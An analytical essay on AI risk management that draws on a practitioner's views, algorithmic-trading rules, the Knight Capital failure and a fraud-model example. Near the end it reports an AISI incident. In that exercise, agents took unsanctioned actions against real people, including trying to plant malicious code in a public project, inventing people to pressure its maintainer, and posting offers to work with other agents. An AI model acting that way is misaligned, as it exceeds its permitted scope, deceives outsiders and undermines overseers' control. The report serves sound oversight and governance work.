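A quick sort of proposals by risk is only useful if it catches the dangerous ones. Agencies used to rate their own risk, but the framework now calculates the rating from their answers. Apolitical points out that this stops an agency from completing the assessment and then deciding for itself that no further action is needed. But the rating still depends on the answers the agency gives. A team that describes its chatbot as handling "general enquiries" may get a lower rating than one that says people will type in their medical history. Reviewers could guard against this by checking a sample of the proposals rated low. Teams should also repeat the sort when a use case changes, such as when an assistant built for staff goes on the public website.

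Triage should also reduce the committee lock that Jacquet complains about, because most proposals would never reach a committee. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* likewise describes the goal of early assessment as triaging AI systems rather than blocking them.

### When the average improves and one group loses

The lender's assistant goes to full assessment, where the team compares it with staff on a typical month of 10,000 enquiries, 2,000 of them from customers with limited English. The figures are invented. The last row shows what the results would be if staff kept answering those 2,000 customers.

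| Who answers | Errors, limited English (2,000) | Errors, other customers (8,000) | All errors (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 (3%) | 240 (3%) | 300 (3%) |
| AI assistant | 100 (5%) | 100 (1.25%) | 200 (2%) |
| Assistant, with staff for limited English | 60 (3%) | 100 (1.25%) | 160 (1.6%) |

The assistant cuts errors by a third overall, but customers with limited English would get two thirds more wrong answers than they do now. They make up a fifth of customers and receive half of the assistant's wrong answers, while staff make mistakes equally often with them and with other customers. A manager who saw only the total would miss this and approve the assistant.

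This could also be a legal problem. NIST, the US standards agency, describes disparate impact as a practice that seems neutral but disproportionately harms a group based on a protected trait. Limited English is often correlated with national origin, though the two aren't the same, so the lender would need a lawyer's view before launch.

Jacquet's test for approval is whether a leader can say with confidence that they understand the risk, can explain "why AI is a better alternative" and how it maintains its performance, and believe that the system is fit for purpose. Hamer adds that a leader who can't say this shouldn't approve the system.

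A leader who wants the assistant to answer everyone can meet the first part of the test by explaining the table. It is harder to defend the claim that AI is the better alternative, because it is better for 8,000 customers but worse for 2,000. Keeping staff for customers with limited English produces the fewest errors and leaves nobody worse off than before, so the leader doesn't need to argue that 140 fewer errors in one group outweigh 40 more in the other.

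That option works only if the lender can tell who needs a member of staff. If it failed to recognise a quarter of the 2,000 customers, the group would suffer 70 errors instead of 60. The lender could reduce this problem by asking every customer at the start whether they want to speak to a person or an interpreter. It would also have to keep enough staff to answer them.

The comparison should include options that don't use AI, such as simpler letters or more interpreters. The US technology policy group CDT (2025) recommends that government agencies decide explicitly whether AI is a stronger solution than the alternatives before they build or buy it, and notes that little guidance exists on how to do this. The comparison also needs a baseline, because a lender that has never counted its staff's mistakes can't know whether the assistant makes fewer.

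To explain how the assistant will maintain its performance, the leader would need to name the figures the lender will watch after launch, including errors among customers with limited English, and the person who will act if those figures get worse. Jacquet's test is useful because it forces a leader to understand the case for a system. It doesn't show that the case is right, since a confident leader could say the sentence just as easily knowing only the overall total. The second line should therefore ask for the evidence behind each part of the sentence.

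### The trouble with risk scores

Much of this assessment work produces a numerical score, and critics can fairly object that the score looks more exact than the judgements behind it. A common method rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so an almost certain nuisance and a very unlikely disaster both score 5. The method also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although nobody has measured either.

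Adding scores together can also let good marks in one area hide bad marks in another. The *AI Risk/Benefit Assessment Framework* from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US group that fights housing discrimination, uses 61 questions to produce one score from 33 to 100. A score of 80 or more indicates that the benefits may substantially outweigh the risks. One step is devoted to fairness metrics, so the lender would at least have to look at its weak point. But the lender could make up the points lost there with careful legal work, and the total would hide the problem much as the 2% average does.

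*RAI Risk Assessment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends basing scores on concrete metrics to keep subjective views out of the result. This helps with error rates, but less with harms such as a customer's humiliation. Measurements can also mislead if the sample is small. With 2,000 customers, a difference between 100 errors and 60 is very unlikely to be chance. In a pilot with 200 customers, the same rates would give 10 errors and 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

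A team can also rate severity on a coarser scale, such as small, medium or large, which avoids arguments over the difference between a 71 and a 74. People can still disagree about whether a harm is medium or large, but the disagreement is visible. New South Wales instead uses fixed scoring rules, so two agencies that give the same answers get the same rating. But if the rules underrate some kind of harm, every agency using them will underrate it.

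These replies are good enough for triage, where a wrong score usually means that a proposal gets too much or too little attention. They are less useful when a leader has to approve a system, because a total score can't show whether the system exceeds the limit for a particular harm. The lender therefore needs a separate threshold for each serious harm. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* takes this approach and has teams record their thresholds, the conflicts between them and the reasons for each choice. If the lender had set a limit of 3% errors for every group, the assistant would fail at 5% for any one group, however good its average was. The team would then have to fix it, limit who uses it or explain in writing why the lender should launch it anyway.

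## Monitoring AI in use: what Jacquet takes from algorithmic trading

An approval shows that a system was good enough when somebody tested it. Its users, its data and sometimes the model itself will change afterwards, so, as Jacquet told Hamer, "You just can't leave it in the wild". On Technology and Security, Jacquet said that nobody should deploy an AI system without monitoring it. For how to do this, Jacquet draws on their old job in compliance for algorithmic traders.

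A trading firm's compliance staff check that it obeys the market's rules. They work separately from the traders, who have a reason to overlook a problem that is making money. For each algorithm, compliance staff need to know what it is meant to do, who runs it and which limits apply. They investigate unusual orders and answer the regulator's questions. Jacquet recalled that a firm that let an algorithm run unmonitored could only try to work out afterwards what had happened.

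Jacquet's main lesson from algorithmic trading is to "monitor, monitor, monitor". Outside finance, they said, most organisations used to release a product and wait for customer feedback. That is too slow for a model whose performance can drop while the product looks the same. Earlier models got worse until somebody retrained them. Suppliers now update generative models regularly, so an organisation has to check after every update that the system still works as intended.

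Traders also had a "red button" for stopping an algorithm, but Jacquet prefers to talk about a fail-safe, which stops the algorithm and replaces it with something safer. The replacement matters wherever people depend on the service. A hospital that switches off a faulty triage tool still has patients to triage, so it needs nurses and a written procedure ready to take over.

Trading firms also keep records that show which algorithm placed which order. A firm that couldn't justify a trade would face "a few questions from the regulators", Jacquet said. Yet traders never handed over the underlying model, though Jacquet remembers one exchange asking for it. A firm can justify a trade without the model by showing what the algorithm was for, what limits it had and what it did. The regulator still has to understand the explanation, and Jacquet said that teaching regulators quickly enough was one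 of the hardest parts of introducing algorithmic trading. Jacquet expects AI to be harder because it affects every regulator at once.

### The same lessons in EU law

The EU has had similar rules in force since January 2018. They come from MiFID II, its main law on investment services, and from RTS 6, a detailed regulation under MiFID II, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The part of MiFID II called *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms* covers what a regulator may ask to see. The last column of the table is an illustration, and its fraud model appears again below.

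| Jacquet's lesson | EU rule for trading firms | Equivalent for a bank's fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor continuously | The trader and an independent risk team watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | The fraud team and the second line both watch how much fraud the model catches |
| Keep a fail-safe | The firm can cancel all its open orders at once, and has another way to manage the positions left over | Staff and older rules take over from the model |
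| Record what systems do | The firm can trace each order to an algorithm and a trader or client, and records who made and approved each software change | The bank logs which version of the model scored each payment |
| Justify actions without handing over the model | The regulator can require a description of the strategies, limits and main controls | The bank explains why it blocked a payment and how it tests the model |

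RTS 6 goes further than Jacquet on two points. A firm must test its shutdown arrangements every year and be able to stop an algorithm without disrupting the market. It must also install a throttle, which disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated person turns it back on.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no such throttle on 1 August 2012. Jacquet doesn't mention the case, but it shows how useful their lessons can be. The details come from the findings of the SEC, the US market regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying those findings.

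In late July Knight set out to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The missed server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that program on. Knight had also moved the part of the old program that counted completed trades, without retesting it, so the program would no longer stop when it should.

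When 212 customer orders reached that server, it kept sending new orders to fill them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight had monitoring, but it was little help. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying the error. Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen didn't show the limit, sounded no alarm and couldn't stop the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

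It had no fail-safe either. Staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so engineers tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started running the old program too. This spread the fault, even though going back to the previous version is the obvious fail-safe for software. A fail-safe therefore needs testing as regularly as the system it replaces.

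Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. It fixed that fault but didn't ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. Hamer describes Jacquet's approach to incidents as detection, response and learning, and Knight fell short on all three. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

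ESMA, the EU's market regulator, still warns about this kind of loop. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to check the running total against the original order when they split a large order into small ones. This check would have caught Knight's error within moments.

### A fraud model on a tight leash

In the slides, Jacquet turns the lessons from trading into a method called "dynamic risk management", meant to keep AI systems "on a tight leash". An organisation decides how much a system's performance may vary, monitors that performance, and adapts the controls as needed. The slides give no example.

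Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a day against a bank's customers, and the bank requires its model to catch at least 90% of them. The bank has therefore accepted up to 100 missed frauds a day. If the catch rate falls to 86%, the model misses 140 a day, 40 more than the limit. If nobody notices for 30 days, 1,200 more frauds get through than the bank had accepted.

The bank also needs some warning before the model reaches the limit. A warning at 91% would cause few false alarms, because a model that normally catches 93% of frauds would fall below 91% by chance on only two or three days a year, assuming the frauds are unrelated. ESMA recommends a similar arrangement for trading, with a "soft block" that alerts the trader as an order nears a limit and a "hard block" that the trader can't override alone. At the bank, the fraud team could handle a warning at 91% itself, but would have to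 involve the second line once the rate fell below 90%.

To decide sensibly what to do at 86%, the bank must already know how well its fail-safe performs. If the fail-safe is an older set of rules that catches only 80% of frauds, switching to it would raise the number missed from 140 to 200. The bank would do better to keep the model running and have staff check the borderline payments. If the model fell below 80%, the older rules would be the safer choice.

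The acceptable range also needs a limit on how many genuine payments the bank stops, because a model could catch every fraud by blocking every payment. Without that limit, a team under pressure to get back to 90% could adjust the model to block more payments, including more genuine ones.

### How far the comparison with trading holds

Knight could have compared the orders entering its system with those leaving it and seen the fault at once. But the bank learns about a missed fraud when a customer complains, perhaps weeks later, so it can't immediately know what share of fraud its model is catching. It can investigate a random sample of approved payments and watch for quicker signs, such as a sudden fall in the number of payments the model flags. For many uses of AI, continuous monitoring means watching imperfect signs like these.

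Trading firms have also found the rules harder to comply with than the table suggests. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on interviews with 19 practitioners in 2021, mostly senior staff at investment firms. One compliance professional thought few people outside the trading and development teams could explain in basic terms what each algorithm did. Another said compliance staff would know only what the programmer told them. Some firms kept registers of their algorithms, but interviewees found these only partly effective, since even a plain-language entry takes some knowledge to understand. One senior manager said his firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade on its own account.

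Several interviewees also doubted the value of real-time monitoring. A surveillance specialist preferred to look for market abuse the next day, when he could see how prices had moved after a suspicious trade. The objection is reasonable for some harms. Although a runaway system needs an alarm within seconds, a lender may need weeks of decisions before it can tell whether its model treats one group unfairly.

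The sample was small and came from the researcher's own network. The interviewees broadly supported the rules, and none could recall an incident caused by failed checks before launch. Even so, the study suggests that rules for monitoring and registers do little if staff in the second line can't understand the systems. This supports Jacquet's advice to train them before scaling AI.

The trading rules are also hard to apply to AI, which ESMA notes is not specifically addressed in either MiFID II or RTS 6. The rules require a new test after a material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a model may count as one. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. A bank that compared its fraud model only with last week's version could miss a slow decline, so it should also compare the model with the version it first approved.

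Trading algorithms react to each other, and AI agents will do the same. One agent's offer to buy could lead another to push up the price, until a shopper pays more for their favorite tennis shoes. Jacquet concedes the biggest difference, which is that market records show who pushed up the price, whereas with agents "none of this is visible in real life". Jacquet expects registers and audits to fill this gap by recording what AI systems exist, what they do and how they interact, so that somebody can justify the interaction.

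A register could show that a shoe shop uses a pricing agent, but finding out why the price rose would take a log of that agent's actions, and probably the logs of rival agents too. Stock exchanges sit between buyers and sellers and see every order sent to them. Agents trading across the open internet have no such central point, and their owners have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. Registers are a sensible start, but someone would also have to set a common format for the logs and give a regulator the power to combine them.

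Jacquet also sees promise in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a real process. An organisation could use one to test how its systems interact and find their limits before they affect anyone. RTS 6 already requires trading firms to test algorithms away from the live market. But when ESMA consulted the industry on RTS 6, many firms said the required stress tests gave artificial results. A simulation of other companies' agents could be just as unrealistic.

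### Telling each audience what it needs

Jacquet said they would never recommend one form of transparency for every use case, and warned that too much openness can create chaos in some circumstances. They distinguish what regulators need from what the public needs. Model cards, which describe what a model can and can't do, are useful to people who oversee AI. Jacquet expects that companies will also have to report on the particular jobs they use AI for, so that regulators can detect illegal activity.

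Jacquet used privacy law as a warning about how to explain AI to the public, saying that long privacy notices helped neither the customer nor the company. They also recalled that the UK's privacy regulator had offered four or five ways of explaining data use to different kinds of people, and that organisations found this guidance very hard to put into practice. Jacquet would start by explaining a system's benefits and possible harms, then work out the best way to reach the people concerned.

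When the bank blocks a payment because of the fraud model, the customer needs to know that software flagged it and how to get it released. The regulator needs to know what share of fraud the model catches and how many genuine payments are blocked. Publishing the exact signs that the model looks for would mostly help criminals. A company writing a short notice can leave out the awkward parts and still call it clear, so the bank should give the customer a way to get a fuller explanation, especially if it refuses to release the money.

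### Does AI create new risks?

Jacquet's reliance on trading and privacy makes most sense if AI's risks are largely familiar. Jacquet told Hamer that AI creates no new risks, but is "amplifying risk and creating new risk source". For example, in the terms of ISO/IEC 23894, an AI assistant that reveals customer records is a new source of the old risk that those records will leak.

Knight's case supports the claim. The SEC wrote that automated trading "amplifies certain risks" and can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Brokers could always send a wrong order, but automation let them send millions in a morning. The claim is also useful, because an organisation that treats AI fraud as fraud already has people who know how to deal with it.

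The hardest case for Jacquet came three months after the interview with Hamer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It allowed them onto the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst episode, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

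One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI could reconstruct this because it had the records of every run, while the maintainer, like Jacquet's shopper, could see only one side of the interaction.

The cause is also harder to identify than the cause of Knight's loss. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 attempted the attack (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and couldn't identify a single one. The SEC, by contrast, traced Knight's loss to one missed server and a piece of old code.

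These results warrant caution because the conditions were unusually permissive and faulty instructions made the task seem impossible in some runs, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it describes the evidence on whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test as "a mixed picture". Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time.

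The organisation's own agent attacked strangers to finish a job it had been given. Security teams usually worry about attacks by outsiders or by employees with a grudge, so a team working from last year's list of risks could easily leave this out. The team should add harmful actions that nobody requested as a separate event. Jacquet could reply that hackers have long slipped malicious code into software, so the agent was only a new source of an old risk. That classification is right, but almost any harm fits an old category if the category is broad enough, and a risk manager can't tell from the category what to look for.

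The incident supports Jacquet's advice on monitoring. The agents' unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, whereas RTS 6 requires trading firms to raise an alert within five seconds. General security monitoring eventually flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

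### AGI and frontier safety

On Technology and Security, recorded in early 2026, Jacquet said they were "not a believer in AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Jacquet didn't explain whether they thought it impossible, far off or badly defined.

Several experts have since forecast that it could come soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Forecasts can be wrong, and Legg's company is trying to build the technology, but these odds are too high for an organisation to base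 its plans on Jacquet's disbelief.

Jacquet takes frontier models, the most capable ones available, seriously. They said that research on the safety of these models was in some conflict with everyday risk management, and that the two had to come closer together. As an example, Jacquet said that researchers study how to stop frontier models from producing child sexual abuse material, but the risk managers who will have to deal with those models also need to understand and use the results. Jacquet saw this starting to happen in some international forums.

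Risk managers could borrow from AISI's response to its own incident. AISI now requires a team to justify giving an agent internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. It also advises designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. A company could apply these measures to an agent that pays its invoices by limiting which sites the agent can reach, stopping any payment to an unknown account and having a clerk ready to take over.
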